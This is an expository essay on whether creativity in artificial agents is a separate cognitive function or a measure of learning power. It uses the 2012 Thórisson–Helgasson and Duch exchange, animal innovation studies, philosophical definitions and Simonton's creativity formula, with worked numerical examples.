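# Creativity in Artificial Agents: A Cognitive Function or a Measure of Learning Power?

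## The 2012 exchange and the terms it uses

Creativity in artificial agents is a machine's capacity to produce behaviour or solutions that are new and, on stricter definitions, also effective and non-obvious. Researchers disagree about what kind of capacity it is. On the *function view*, creativity depends on its own mechanism, process or drive, which a designer would have to supply, just as they have to supply a memory. On the *measure view*, creativity emerges from general learning, and how much of it a system shows indicates how powerful the learning is.

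The difference matters to anyone building an agent. If the function view is right, an agent without the creative mechanism will lack creativity however well it learns, whereas if the measure view is right, designers would do better to improve the agent's learning, and creativity will follow. People who evaluate agents must also decide whether to test creativity separately, and current schemes differ. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, rates AI on nine scales in its AI Capability Indicators of 2025, including one for creativity that is separate from problem solving and from knowledge, learning and memory. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, divide general intelligence into ten faculties and leave creativity out. They note that creative products are usually judged by novelty and quality, that quality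 is subjective and varies by domain, and that both may be features of intelligent behaviour in general. They propose testing some of the ingredients of creativity instead, such as the ability to generate many distinct ideas. Because their faculties describe what a system can accomplish and not how it does so, leaving creativity out does not commit them to the measure view, though the last of their reasons comes close to it.

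Proponents of the two views argued with each other directly in 2012, in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with something like the breadth of human abilities. In *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, Thórisson and Helgasson (2012), both at Reykjavik University, compared nine designs for artificial minds by how well each could support an autonomous machine. Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012) then edited nine comments on the article, with replies from Thórisson and Helgasson, as *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy: Commentary and Response*. Włodzisław Duch, a computer scientist at universities in Toruń and Singapore, wrote one of the nine himself, "Autonomy Requires Creativity and Meta-Learning". It fills about two pages, and the reply is a single paragraph.

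### Architectures and functions

A cognitive architecture is a design that specifies which processes an artificial mind has and how they work together. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, report that most surveys define it as a blueprint for intelligence, meaning a proposal about mental representations and the procedures that operate on them. Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, limits the term to whatever stays constant over time and across domains. This includes memory stores but not their contents, just as a building's architecture includes its floors and doors but not its chairs.

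Soar, an architecture about thirty years old in 2012, illustrates the division. As Thórisson and Helgasson describe it, Soar runs in a repeating decision cycle. When it meets a problem, it searches its memory for relevant knowledge. If it finds too little, it sets a sub-goal and searches again on a smaller problem. Once it has a solution, it stores a compact version, a "chunk", that it can apply directly the next time. Chunks accumulate with experience, while the cycle and the chunk-making procedure stay as designed.

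A cognitive function is a capacity with its own identifiable job and mechanism in a mind or architecture, such as memory or attention. Neither side in 2012 defined the term, though Thórisson and Helgasson also applied it to perception, reasoning and planning. Creativity was not usually counted as one. In their survey of 84 architectures, Kotseruba and Tsotsos treat perception, attention, action selection, memory, learning and reasoning as the core abilities.

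*Artwork creation by a cognitive architecture integrating computational creativity* (2016) distinguishes capabilities that a designer introduces directly from those that emerge from the interaction of an architecture's components. The nine architectures in the 2012 comparison include examples of both kinds for attention. Programmers write the attention mechanism by hand in Ymir, an architecture for conversational characters. In AKIRA, a form of attention emerges as activation spreads between modules and gives priority to those most relevant to the situation. The argument about creativity is over whether it could emerge in a similar way, and from what. Langley adds that some abilities missing from existing architectures may require a change to the architecture, while others may require only new kinds of knowledge within it. He thinks researchers can find out which only by trying.

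### Autonomy and the exploration robot

Thórisson and Helgasson wanted a definition of autonomy that requires more than automation. A washing machine is automatic because it runs without help once started, and they suggest that even a car that drives itself from Boston to San Francisco might be merely automatic. They define an autonomous system as one that performs tasks in an environment without outside direction, and handles unforeseen variation in both the tasks and the environment by learning and adapting in ways that improve its performance on its high-level goals. Since the definition includes learning, a machine that handled every surprise with a fixed set of responses would not qualify.

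Their example is an exploration robot. Its makers can send it, without special preparation, to places as different as the surface of Mars, the Sahara, the Amazon jungle and the depths of the ocean, and they do not know beforehand which it will face. Its body can withstand them all. It has some general knowledge and the high-level goals of exploring and surviving, but no mission-specific knowledge. On arrival it has to find out quickly which of its actuators work best there, because energy, processing capacity and time are limited and some threats must be dealt with by a deadline.

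The authors use this scenario to derive what the robot's mind must contain. The surroundings provide more sensory data than the robot can process, so it needs attention. To direct its attention well, it needs expectations about what will happen next, and therefore some ability to predict. It can't rely on trial and error when a mistake is irreversible, and it can't observe many causes directly, so it has to reason and build models that fill the gaps. It also needs enough introspection to evaluate and improve its own operation. The derivation does not include creativity, which is probably why Duch objects, since a robot alone in the Amazon could face a problem that its makers never imagined.

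Thórisson and Helgasson took four themes from the example and used them to compare the architectures. Realtime operation means keeping pace with events in the outside world. Resource management means deciding how to allocate limited computation, memory and time. Learning is a system's general ability to improve its performance over time. In meta-learning, a system improves its performance by changing how it learns and how it controls its own workings. Soar learns by adding to its stock of chunks, but its learning mechanisms are fixed, so it cannot improve how it learns. Thórisson and Helgasson allowed that a system could have some autonomy without meta-learning but expected far more autonomy with it.

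Each architecture could earn up to five points per theme, but the scheme had no column for creativity. The totals ranged from 6 out of 20 for ACT-R, a model of human cognition, to 17 for Ikon Flux, an architecture that can reconfigure its own structure while it runs. The authors estimated these scores themselves and warned that Ikon Flux had not yet been rigorously evaluated scientifically. Ikon Flux was also a main influence on the architecture of a project that helped fund their review.

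Neither the article nor the reply to Duch defines "learning power", although the phrase is central to the reply. The article's account of learning does contain the parts of a definition. Systems differ in how much exposure they need to acquire a skill, how reliable the skill then is, and whether they can learn from observation and instruction as well as from their own actions. Learning power is therefore how well, how widely and how quickly a system improves its behaviour from experience.

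Other commentators found the terms too loose. Cristiano Castelfranchi, of the Italian research institute ISTC-CNR, argued that autonomy is relational, in that an agent is always autonomous *from* something, such as its surroundings or other agents, and *with respect to* something, such as planning or the choice of goals. Pei Wang, of Temple University, wanted clearer definitions of autonomy, architecture and meta-learning. In his example, which also bears on creativity, one system has an inference rule built into its architecture, while another holds an equivalent statement among its beliefs. If both systems make the same revision, the first counts as meta-learning and the second only as learning. Whether something belongs to the architecture can therefore depend on how a designer happened to divide the system.

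In their response, Thórisson and Helgasson defended an intuitive sense of autonomy, based on the robot, as good enough for a first comparison. But they partly departed from it in their reply to another commentator, Nikolaos Mavridis, where they wrote that full autonomy requires a system to make its own goals. The robot receives its high-level goals from its makers.

### Duch's objection

Duch complained that the article ignored creativity, imagination, intuition and insight, as had a series of earlier reviews of cognitive architectures, including his own from 2008. He considered all humans and many animals creative in the sense that they understand things and produce novel expressions or behaviours, even though very few people know enough science to create a theory worth a Nobel Prize. He argued that autonomous systems continually face problems that require new sequences of movement, action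 and thought. He described the brain mechanisms behind creativity as biased variation followed by selection. He held that computational models can capture these mechanisms, but that cognitive architectures had so far failed to incorporate them.

In the title of his comment, Duch claimed that autonomy "requires" creativity, but in the text he only asked whether autonomy is possible without it and remarked that the missing mechanisms "may be important on the road to full autonomy". He also wanted a more ambitious form of meta-learning than the article's, in which systems search the space of possible models and recombine modules that already do useful work, and he regarded this kind of learning as connected to creativity. His position is therefore closer to his opponents' than his title suggests, since they too expected a great deal from systems that reorganise themselves.

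### The four claims in the reply

Thórisson and Helgasson began by agreeing that creativity is an important aspect of AGI systems. They doubted that aiming at it directly, for its own sake, would be fruitful. Their paragraph makes four separate claims:

1. Creativity is not an explicit cognitive function. It is a surface phenomenon that emerges from the cognitive processes of the underlying architecture.
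2. Creativity is "more of a measure of the learning power of the system". As learning mechanisms become more powerful, the new behaviours that they generate should become more sophisticated.
3. Creativity lies on a spectrum. At the bottom, any animal that can generate new behaviour counts as creative, given some minimum difference that justifies the word "new". An agent that finds truly novel, non-obvious solutions is more creative than one whose solutions are run-of-the-mill.
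4. Only the low end of the spectrum seems necessary for autonomy.

The two ends of the spectrum correspond to two senses of "creativity". In the *weak sense*, it means producing any behaviour that differs from the system's earlier behaviour by some minimum amount. In the *strong sense*, it means producing solutions that are new, effective and non-obvious. The exploration robot might be creative in the weak sense the first time it changed its gait on soft sand. If it worked out how to free a trapped wheel by using its sensor mast as a lever, and this worked, it would arguably be creative in the strong sense too.

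A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone can agree that there is no separate creative function and still deny that creativity measures learning power, because a machine that learns nothing might find non-obvious solutions through a very large memory or a search fast enough to cover options nobody has tried. Creativity could also rise and fall with learning power and yet depend on a dedicated mechanism, just as resting heart rate is a fair indicator of fitness even though the heart is an organ with its own function.

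The spectrum favours neither the function view nor the measure view. Duch seems to assume something similar, with creative animals at one end and Nobel laureates at the other. A critic could still reject the spectrum and argue that inventing something non-obvious differs in kind from merely doing something new.

The claim about autonomy depends on the spectrum, or at least on some distinction between weak and strong creativity, because without one there is no low end, but it doesn't depend on the claims about function and measurement. A defender of the function view could grant that the robot would manage on Mars without a creative mechanism, and conclude that designers should add one only to machines meant for invention. A defender of the measure view could believe that the Amazon is full of problems with no obvious solution, and conclude that the robot would need strong creativity there.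 Its designers would then try to provide it by building a better learner.

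## Creativity as any new behaviour

The weak sense of creativity depends on what Thórisson and Helgasson, in the exchange that Duch and colleagues edited, call "some measure of minimum difference" between new behaviour and old, but the two don't choose one. Without such a measure, every action would count as creative, because every action differs from every earlier one in some respect, if only in its timing.

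### The record, the description and the distance

A behaviour is new only relative to some record of earlier behaviour. Thórisson and Helgasson seem to mean the system's own past, since they write of a system performing new behaviours as its knowledge grows. Philosophers usually make the same choice for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) explains that Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz developed it first, because it was new to Newton. The philosopher Margaret Boden calls such ideas psychologically creative, and calls an idea historically creative if nobody has had it before. Any historically new idea is also new to its creator, so a test against the creator's own past is easier to pass. Anyone applying that test to a system must also decide when its past begins. If the exploration robot's makers trained it in simulation before launch, a gait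 that it first uses on Mars may be one it already used many times in training.

Observers also have to decide how finely to describe behaviour. *Animal innovation defined and operationalized* (Ramsey, Bastian and van Schaik, 2007) notes that a very fine description makes each performance a new type of behaviour, while a coarse one puts quite different actions under one name. Orangutans, for example, make a "kiss-squeak" by sucking in air through pursed lips, sometimes against a palm, a fist, a fingertip, leaves or a tree trunk. Ramsey and his colleagues would decide whether squeaking on a fist is a different behaviour from squeaking on a palm by looking at how the animals use the two. They are separate behaviours if the animals use them in different situations, but the same behaviour if the animals switch between them within a single bout.

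The remaining choice is how large a difference must be. With all three settings fixed, the weak sense has an exact form. Let $R$ be the record, $d$ a distance between behaviours under the chosen description, and $\theta$ the minimum difference. Then a behaviour $b$ is new if

$$d(b, r) \geq \theta \quad \text{for every } r \text{ in } R.$$

A system is creative in the weak sense if it produces such a behaviour.

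### A worked example

Evolutionary computing, in which researchers breed programs through repeated variation and selection, offers one way to set the distance. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley used a *sparseness score* in novelty search, a method that selects candidates for being different and ignores whether they are any good. The score of a behaviour $x$ is its mean distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours among the behaviours already seen:

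$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, \mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour. A high score means that few earlier behaviours were similar.

Suppose a robot's designers describe each outing by where it ends, in metres east and north of the base. The robot has made three outings, which ended at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and the designers set $k$ to 3. An outing that ends at (1,1) is 1.41 metres from (0,0) and 1 metre from each of the other two, so it scores about 1.14. An outing that ends at (4,3) is 5, 4.24 and 4.47 metres from the three points, so it scores about 4.57. With a threshold of 2, only the outing that ends at (4,3) counts as new.

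The designers could also have added the robot's gait to the description, as in the last row of this table, where 0 means walking and 3 means hopping. The robot hopped to (1,1) and walked everywhere else.

| Settings | Outing to (1,1) | Outing to (4,3) |
|---|---|---|
| Position in metres, threshold 2 | 1.14, not new | 4.57, new |
| Position in metres, threshold 1 | 1.14, new | 4.57, new |
| Position in metres, threshold 5 | 1.14, not new | 4.57, not new |
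| Position in tens of metres, threshold 2 | 0.11, not new | 0.46, not new |
| Position in metres plus gait, threshold 2 | 3.21, new | 4.57, new |

The robot does the same things in every row. Its designers can make it creative, in the weak sense, by lowering a threshold or recording one more feature. They can justify some settings better than others, such as recording features that affect how well the robot explores, but the phrase "minimum difference" doesn't determine which settings they should use.

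Averaging over neighbours can also count an exact repeat as new. If the designers add (4,3) to the record and the robot goes back there, its three nearest neighbours are at distances of 0, 4.24 and 4.47. The mean distance is 2.90, which is above the threshold of 2. This does little harm in novelty search, which aims to find thinly explored regions, but it is wrong for a definition of new behaviour. Setting $k$ to 1 removes the problem, because the score is then the distance to the closest earlier behaviour, and a repeat scores 0.

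### Porpoises, pigeons and a crow

Animal trainers were rewarding new behaviour long before researchers defined a sparseness score. The best-known case comes from a 1969 report by Karen Pryor, Richard Haag and Joseph O'Reilly on two rough-toothed dolphins, which they called porpoises. Pryor and Chase (2014) retell it in *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior*. At Sea Life Park in Hawaii, trainers showed audiences how they begin to train a behaviour, by blowing a whistle the moment the animal does something they want and then giving it a fish. They wanted a new behaviour for each of four daily shows. A dolphin named Malia began to offer new behaviours unprompted. She coasted upside down with her tail in the air, swam in corkscrews, and drew lines in the silt on the tank floor with her dorsal fin.

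Pryor's team then tried to produce the same effect in Hou, an inexperienced juvenile, by rewarding a different type of movement in each session. Progress was slow. At one point Hou repeated the same pattern of leaping, circling and leaping again 25 times in twelve and a half minutes without a reward. On the sixteenth day of training she suddenly became very active. She performed a mid-air flip 44 times, mixed with movements that had earned fish before and three that the team had not seen her make: an upside-down tail slap, a sideways swipe of the tail and a spin in the air. Training ended after 33 sessions, when her movements had become so complex that the trainers struggled to tell them apart and describe them.

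Whether the two dolphins count as creative depends on what their behaviour is compared with. According to Pryor and Chase, Hou's movements fell within the range that people had observed in her species, while Malia's differed from anything the trainers had seen in any dolphin. The team's working criterion instead counted any movement outside the animal's normal swimming as novel. Hou counts as creative by that criterion and when compared with her own past behaviour, but not when compared with what people had observed in her species.

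It is less clear whether the dolphins learned to be novel. Behaviour analysts often cite the study as proof that trainers can reinforce novelty itself, but Holth (2012), in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, argues that the original report leaves this questionable. Pryor and Chase acknowledge that the team could not keep to its plan with Hou and sometimes rewarded old behaviours to keep her responding. They also note that behaviour generally becomes more varied when rewards become scarcer. Withholding fish could therefore have produced some of Hou's variety even if she had not learned that new behaviour earned rewards.

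Later researchers made the test stricter. Pryor rewarded behaviours that a dolphin had not shown in previous sessions. Kuczaj and Eskelinen report that more recent experimenters have also asked dolphins for new behaviours within a session. *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins* describes a test in which a dolphin could not pass off an old behaviour as new by adding something to the end of it. The researchers scored the animals on four scales from human creativity research: fluency, flexibility, elaboration and originality. Unlike a single yes-or-no verdict, these scales distinguish an animal that produces many slight variants from one that produces a few very unusual movements.

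An experiment with budgerigars comes closest to the formal definition. Manabe, Staddon and Cleaveland (1997), whose work Pryor and Chase review, had a computer analyse each call and release food only if it differed enough from the bird's previous calls, up to the last three. The birds modified and recombined their existing calls. One bird met the requirement by pecking the wall of the chamber. Because the computer compared each call with at most three earlier ones, a bird with four distinct calls could have rotated through them indefinitely and earned food every time, without producing anything new after the fourth.

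In 1984 Robert Epstein and three colleagues tested pigeons on a version of a problem that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had given to chimpanzees. They trained the birds to push a box towards a spot on the floor and, separately, to climb onto a fixed box and peck a small toy banana. Then they hung the banana out of reach and put the box elsewhere in the chamber. The birds looked back and forth between the two, pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked. Birds that had learned to climb and peck but not to push towards a target failed. The successful pigeons had learned each action before but had not performed them all in this sequence, so their behaviour counts as new only if we compare whole sequences rather than individual actions.

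Epstein explained such performances without any special faculty of insight. *Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires* (Epstein, 1987) describes *resurgence*, the tendency for behaviours that worked in similar conditions in the past to return when a recently successful one stops working. Several old skills then become available at once and can combine. On this account, a pigeon needs a suitable training history and ordinary learning processes, which fits the view of creativity as a measure of learning power. However, the experimenters had chosen the component skills with the solution in mind.

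Later observations can change whether a behaviour counts as new, as happened with Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik reported that Betty had bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Many people took this as a striking invention. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught crows of her species also bend their tools when they have pliable plant stems to work with. Tool bending is therefore not new for the species. It may not have been new for Betty either, since she came from the wild, where nobody had watched everything she did. Bending metal wire may well have been new to her, but that describes the act more narrowly. The later report removes one reason for thinking that Betty must have worked the technique out on the spot, though it doesn't show that she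 didn't understand what she was doing.

### What biologists count as innovation

Biologists who study new behaviour in animals usually call it *innovation*, and they have tried to define it more narrowly than the weak sense does. Ramsey and colleagues define it as the process that generates in an individual a learned behaviour that is new to that individual and "not simply a consequence of social learning or environmental induction". Environmental induction means that a change in the surroundings reliably produces the behaviour in all or most of the animals exposed to it.

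They illustrate the exclusions with an imaginary chimpanzee, Eureka, whose group has always cracked nuts with branches. One day she uses a stone, and it becomes her habit, which counts as innovation. If she had picked up the technique from a female in a neighbouring group, it would be social learning. If a forest fire had destroyed the branches and most of the group had switched to stones, it would be environmental induction. Eureka is creative in the weak sense in all three cases, because cracking nuts with a stone is new to her. The exploration robot's new gait on soft sand might also fail the narrower test, if every robot of the same design would change its gait there.

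The requirement that the behaviour be learned also excludes *improvisation*, which Ramsey and colleagues define as a new behaviour that has no effect on the chance of its happening again. An animal could in principle improvise constantly without ever innovating. A chimpanzee that eats an unfamiliar fruit has innovated if it afterwards seeks out or avoids the fruit, but has only improvised if it is as likely to eat the fruit as before.

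These categories have no sharp boundaries. The authors describe a triangle with innovation, social learning and environmental induction at its corners, and accept that any line between innovative and other behaviour is partly arbitrary. They place inventions, which are rarer, more novel and more demanding, at the innovation corner, and "weak innovations", which depend considerably on the surroundings or on other animals, further away.

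Their definition was meant to replace an earlier one by Simon Reader and Kevin Laland, who counted a new learned behaviour as an innovation only if it was new to the whole population. Ramsey and colleagues objected that the number of innovations would then depend on the size of the population and how long people had watched it. In a commentary published with the article, Reader replied that biologists in the field find it hard to distinguish an animal's independent discovery from something it has copied. He also thought it was a mistake to exclude environmental induction, because new circumstances prompt much innovation and are where it is most useful. This second point matters for the robot, because its makers want it to change its behaviour when its surroundings require it.

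Other critics disagreed about whether the definition was too narrow or too wide. Giraldeau, Lefebvre and Morand-Ferron (2007), in *Can a restrictive definition lead to biases and tautologies?*, considered it so restrictive that it was no significant improvement. Kendal (2007) and two co-authors thought it was too broad in some areas and too restrictive in others. Gyula Gajdon wanted a method for determining how novel a behaviour is, which the definition doesn't provide. Lauren McCall objected that evolutionary biologists keep the word "innovation" for a novelty that has spread through a group, and would call Eureka's discovery an invention. In a later paper, Ramsey and Meneganzin still find some researchers defining innovation for the organism and others for the population.

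### Whether the weak sense is trivial

Reader also objected that defining innovation at the level of the individual makes it hard to distinguish from ordinary individual learning. The weak sense of creativity is more open to this objection because it has none of the exclusions that Ramsey and colleagues introduced. If nearly everything counts as creative in the weak sense, calling a system creative in that sense tells us almost nothing about it.

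If any new behaviour counts as creative, a random generator is creative. A program that sends random commands to a robot's motors will soon produce a movement very different from all the earlier ones, even though the program learns nothing and the movement serves no purpose. Kant remarked that there can be "original nonsense", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a meaningless string of letters, which is new but worthless. Many theorists therefore require creative products to be valuable as well as new, a condition that belongs to the strong sense.

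The generator is a particular problem for Thórisson and Helgasson because they take creativity to measure learning power. The generator has none, yet it can produce more new behaviour than a good learner, which tends to settle on what works. Raising the threshold for what counts as new doesn't reliably put the learner ahead, because random commands can produce large differences as well as small ones. If the space of behaviours is bounded, the generator eventually runs out of new ones, but so does a learner confined to the same space. In a yard ten metres square, for example, an agent described only by where it stops can have at most about forty stopping places that are all at least two metres apart.

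Almost any system that learns also counts as creative by this standard. Thórisson and Helgasson write that "learning implies that a system will perform new behaviors". Their definition of autonomy already includes learning, so if learning always brings new behaviour, the claim that autonomy requires weak creativity adds nothing to the definition. However, some learning may not produce new behaviour, depending on how the behaviour is described. When Soar stores a chunk and later solves the same problem faster, its behaviour is new only if observers record the time taken as well as the answer. An animal that learns to ignore a harmless noise has dropped a response without adding one.

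A defender can accept most of this and reply that a minimum standard is supposed to be easy to meet. The standard still excludes some systems. If observers describe a machine's behaviour by which response it gives, a machine with a fixed list of responses fails once it has given every response on it, however sensible those responses are.

Creativity in the weak sense can also be observed. To judge whether a behaviour is new, an observer needs a record of earlier behaviour and a way to compare, but does not need to assess the behaviour's value or know the mechanism behind it. A computer could make this judgement for the budgerigars. Ramsey and colleagues count a similar openness about mechanism as an advantage of their own definition, because it lets researchers find out how often innovations come from accident and how often from foresight or insight. This openness is also useful in the dispute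 between the function view and the measure view, because a definition that mentioned a mechanism would favour one side from the start. In practice, though, biologists seldom witness the first occurrence of a behaviour in the wild, and Hou's trainers eventually could no longer describe what they were seeing.

Researchers can also say that one behaviour differs more from the record than another, and they can apply the same procedure to a dolphin, a crow or a robot. The resulting numbers are harder to compare, because no common unit relates a metre of a robot's displacement to a change in a budgerigar's call. Counting innovations avoids the problem of units but creates others. Ramsey and colleagues, studying wild orangutans, report 19 clear or probable innovations at one site in Borneo and 43 for orangutans in general. They warn that such totals reflect how well animals pass on discoveries as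 well as how readily they make them, and that observers may have missed behaviours at some sites.

Their learning requirement suggests a way to exclude the random generator. If a new behaviour counts only when producing it changes the chance of its recurring, the generator's output does not count, because each command is independent of the last. This also excludes one-off solutions, even brilliant ones. Individual learners still qualify whenever they add something to their repertoire. Weak creativity defined this way is hard to distinguish from learning, so any correlation between the two at the low end of the spectrum is close to true by definition and cannot count as evidence for the measure view.

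## Creativity as novel, non-obvious solutions

A program that sends random commands to a robot's motors counts as creative in the weak sense, because that sense doesn't require new behaviour to be useful. Most psychologists accept a definition that excludes the program. This *standard definition* requires a creative product to be valuable as well as new, though psychologists variously describe the value as usefulness, effectiveness or appropriateness to the task. The strong sense also requires a solution to be non-obvious. These conditions bring the definition closer to what people usually mean by "creative", but they make creativity harder to observe, because someone has to judge whether a solution works and to whom it would have been obvious.

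### Whether a creative product must be valuable

Many philosophers dispute the value condition. Its defenders usually cite Kant's original nonsense, which is new but not creative. In *Creativity Without Value*, Hills and Bird (2018) reply that this shows only that newness is not enough, and they propose imagination, rather than value, as the missing ingredient. A meaningless string of letters represents nothing, so producing it took no imagination, and Hills and Bird can exclude it without judging its value.

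Immoral inventions are a more direct problem for the value condition. A torturer can devise an ingenious new instrument that does nothing but harm, and many people would still call it creative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berys Gaut requires only that a creative thing be good *of its kind*, so the instrument may be good as a method of torture without being good. Livingston, in *Explicating ‘creativity’*, proposes that the creator must have devised an effective means to some end, which may be good, bad or indifferent.

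Livingston illustrates his proposal with three high jumpers. Valeriy Brumel set six world records, starting in 1961, with the familiar straddle technique. His jumps were exceptional but not creative, because he used the same means as everyone else. Richard Fosbury developed a new technique, jumping with his back to the bar, and won an Olympic gold medal with it in 1968. Debbie Brill developed a similar technique on her own about two years after he did. Livingston counts both Fosbury and Brill as creative because each devised a new and effective means of clearing the bar.

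Hills and Bird think that even these weaker conditions demand too much. They imagine a torturer who builds a new variation on the rack and finds that it kills its victims before they have suffered much. The device is bad in itself, bad as a method of torture and disappointing to its maker, yet he may still have been creative in thinking of it. They also cite failures from the history of mathematics. Gottlob Frege tried to derive mathematics from the laws of logic, but his system contained a contradiction. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri published several failed attempts to prove Euclid's fifth postulate. Later mathematicians ignored them, but historians recognise the creativity in his work.

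Livingston would judge whether a failure was creative by whether some part of it succeeded. Early aviators built machines that crashed because they lacked steering, and he would call such a machine creative if it generated enough lift to leave the ground, which earlier ones had not. He denies that an elaborate new chess opening is creative if it loses to any moderately skilled opponent. By the same reasoning, the failed rack would count as creative only if some part of it did its job.

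Much of this disagreement arises because Hills and Bird define a trait of people, while Livingston defines creative actions and achievements. Someone can have the trait and still produce a failure, just as a good archer can miss. The best evidence for Hills and Bird's view also concerns the trait. The astronomer William Herschel discovered Uranus and infrared radiation, but he also believed the Sun was inhabited. It would be odd to credit his true and false ideas to different psychological abilities.

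The strong sense describes solutions, and a device that doesn't do its job is not a solution, so that definition should require effectiveness even if Hills and Bird are right about the trait. Their argument still matters for measurement, because they hold that imagination tends to produce valuable work only when the creator also has good models to follow and the judgement to tell good ideas from bad ones. Counting successes measures all of these together, so someone who measures creativity that way could mistake an imaginative system with poor judgement for one that has no imagination.

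### Surprise and newness

A definition that requires only newness and effectiveness would still count a pocket calculator as creative. When someone uses one to multiply two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before, the answer is new and correct, but hardly creative. Boden's definition excludes such cases by requiring a creative idea to be "new, surprising, and valuable".

Boden distinguishes three types of creativity by how the creator produces the surprise. *Combinatorial* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when someone first imagined a horse with wings or when Niels Bohr compared the atom to the solar system. The other two types depend on what she calls a *conceptual space*, a set of basic elements and rules for combining them. The rules of chess and the conventions of a musical style each define such a space.

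*Exploratory* creativity means finding something new that the rules of a conceptual space already allow. Boden's example is Dickens's description of Scrooge, which piles up adjectives before a noun, as English grammar permits. *Transformational* creativity means changing the rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Arnold Schoenberg gave up the rule that a piece of music must begin and end in the same key. Nikolai Lobachevsky dropped the parallel postulate, which Saccheri had tried to prove, and arrived at a new geometry.

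An idea can also be new in the two ways that Boden distinguishes, to its creator or in all of history. Brill's jump was new to her but not in history, and Livingston thinks newness to the creator is enough for creativity. He adds that people often care about historical newness too. Newton's and Leibniz's followers argued over who had invented calculus first, and learning that both men had been equally original would not have settled the dispute.

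It is hard to establish whether an idea is new to its creator when the creator is a language model, a program that learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing. The idea may have been in the model's training data, and *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024) notes that such models occasionally copy large amounts of text from that data. An observer who has not searched the data can't tell whether the model worked out the idea or reproduced it.

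### The patent test

Whether a solution is surprising also depends on the observer. The United States Patent Office patents only inventions that are new, useful and nonobvious, and its examiners judge obviousness from the standpoint of someone with "ordinary skill in the art", meaning normal expertise in the field. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, recommends this approach as a model for psychologists.

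In outline, an examiner establishes what earlier inventions in the field already contained, identifies how the new one differs, and asks whether the difference would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, rather than to a layperson or a genius. If the exploration robot freed its trapped wheel by using its sensor mast as a lever, the examiner would ask whether a competent designer of such robots would have thought of that solution.

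Two other American patent rules are relevant to machines. The examiner considers what would have been obvious before the application was filed, so later progress cannot make an invention obvious in retrospect. Under the statute, how an inventor arrived at an invention does not affect whether it can be patented, so a tedious search can lead to a patent just as a sudden insight can.

Many philosophers would not call an approach creative if it depends centrally on guessing, luck, a random process or the mechanical checking of every possibility. Duede (2025) reports general agreement on this in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* and illustrates it with the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The young Gauss is said to have noticed that the numbers form fifty pairs that each add up to 101, which gives 5,050. A computer that adds the numbers one after another gets the same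 answer without using any structure in the problem.

### Simonton's formula

In 2012, Simonton turned the patent criteria into quantities by defining creativity as the product of novelty, utility and surprise, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Because he multiplied them, an idea that scores zero on any one of them has no creativity. Adding them would give a high score to a reinvented wheel for its usefulness and to an aeroplane made of cinder blocks for its originality.

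He later gave a version for the individual creator, which *Scientific Creativity* (2021) sets out in full:

$$c = (1-p) \times u \times (1-v)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the idea when the creator starts on the problem. It is 1 if the idea comes at once and before any other, and 0 if it does not come spontaneously in the first session. The final utility of the idea, $u$, runs from 0 for a useless idea to 1 for an idea that meets every requirement. How much the creator knows about that utility before producing the idea is $v$, which runs from 0 for complete ignorance, through about 0.5 for a hunch, to 1 for certainty. So $1-p$ stands for originality and $1-v$ for surprise.

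The trapped wheel can illustrate how the formula works. The values in this table are invented.

| What the robot does | p | u | v | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses slowly, as it usually does, and frees the wheel | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Levers the wheel out with its sensor mast | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.77 |
| Sends random commands to its motors, and the wheel stays stuck | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
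| Uses the mast, which it already knew would work but hardly ever tries | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The routine answer is perfectly useful, but it scores almost nothing because the robot was likely to try it and knew that it would work. The mast trick scores highly because it was improbable, it worked well and the robot learned something from it. In the last row, the robot makes the same movement with the same result but learns little. Without the term for $v$, both uses of the mast would score about 0.86. Simonton calls cases like the last row *irrational suppression*, since a rational agent that knows an idea is good should be likely to use it.

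Simonton's treatment of surprise differs from the patent test that inspired it, because a patent examiner asks what would have surprised an ordinary practitioner, while $v$ describes what the creator knew. A beginner who rediscovers a textbook trick can therefore score highly with no prospect of a patent. An outstanding engineer who patents a device she was sure would work from the start might score close to zero. Simonton recognises this difference and calls for separate definitions of creativity at the personal and social levels (Simonton, 2021).

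### What the formula leaves out

One problem with the formula is that it can give a lucky solution a high score. If the random commands happen to free the wheel, $p$ is 0.01, $u$ is 1, $v$ is 0 and $c$ is 0.99, which is higher than for the mast trick. This would not trouble Simonton, because he thinks that creative ideas come from partly blind variation and that the creator must test them afterwards. But the formula has no term for testing, so it cannot distinguish a system that recognises and keeps its lucky finds from one that goes on sending random commands.

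The formula also rates a single idea, not the system that produced it. Averaging over all of a system's ideas would bring the random generator's score nearly to zero. But averaging would also penalise prolific creators, who, according to *Scientific Creativity*, have to risk proportionately more uncreative ideas to produce more creative ones. The formula does not account for how important or difficult the problem was, or for whether an agent produced the idea intentionally.

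Multiplying the criteria is open to dispute. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, propose a weighted geometric mean, which lets assessors weight the criteria differently in different contexts. A geometric mean also falls to zero when any criterion does, but it gives middling ideas higher scores. An idea that scores 0.8 on each of three criteria gets 0.8 by an equally weighted geometric mean and 0.51 by multiplication.

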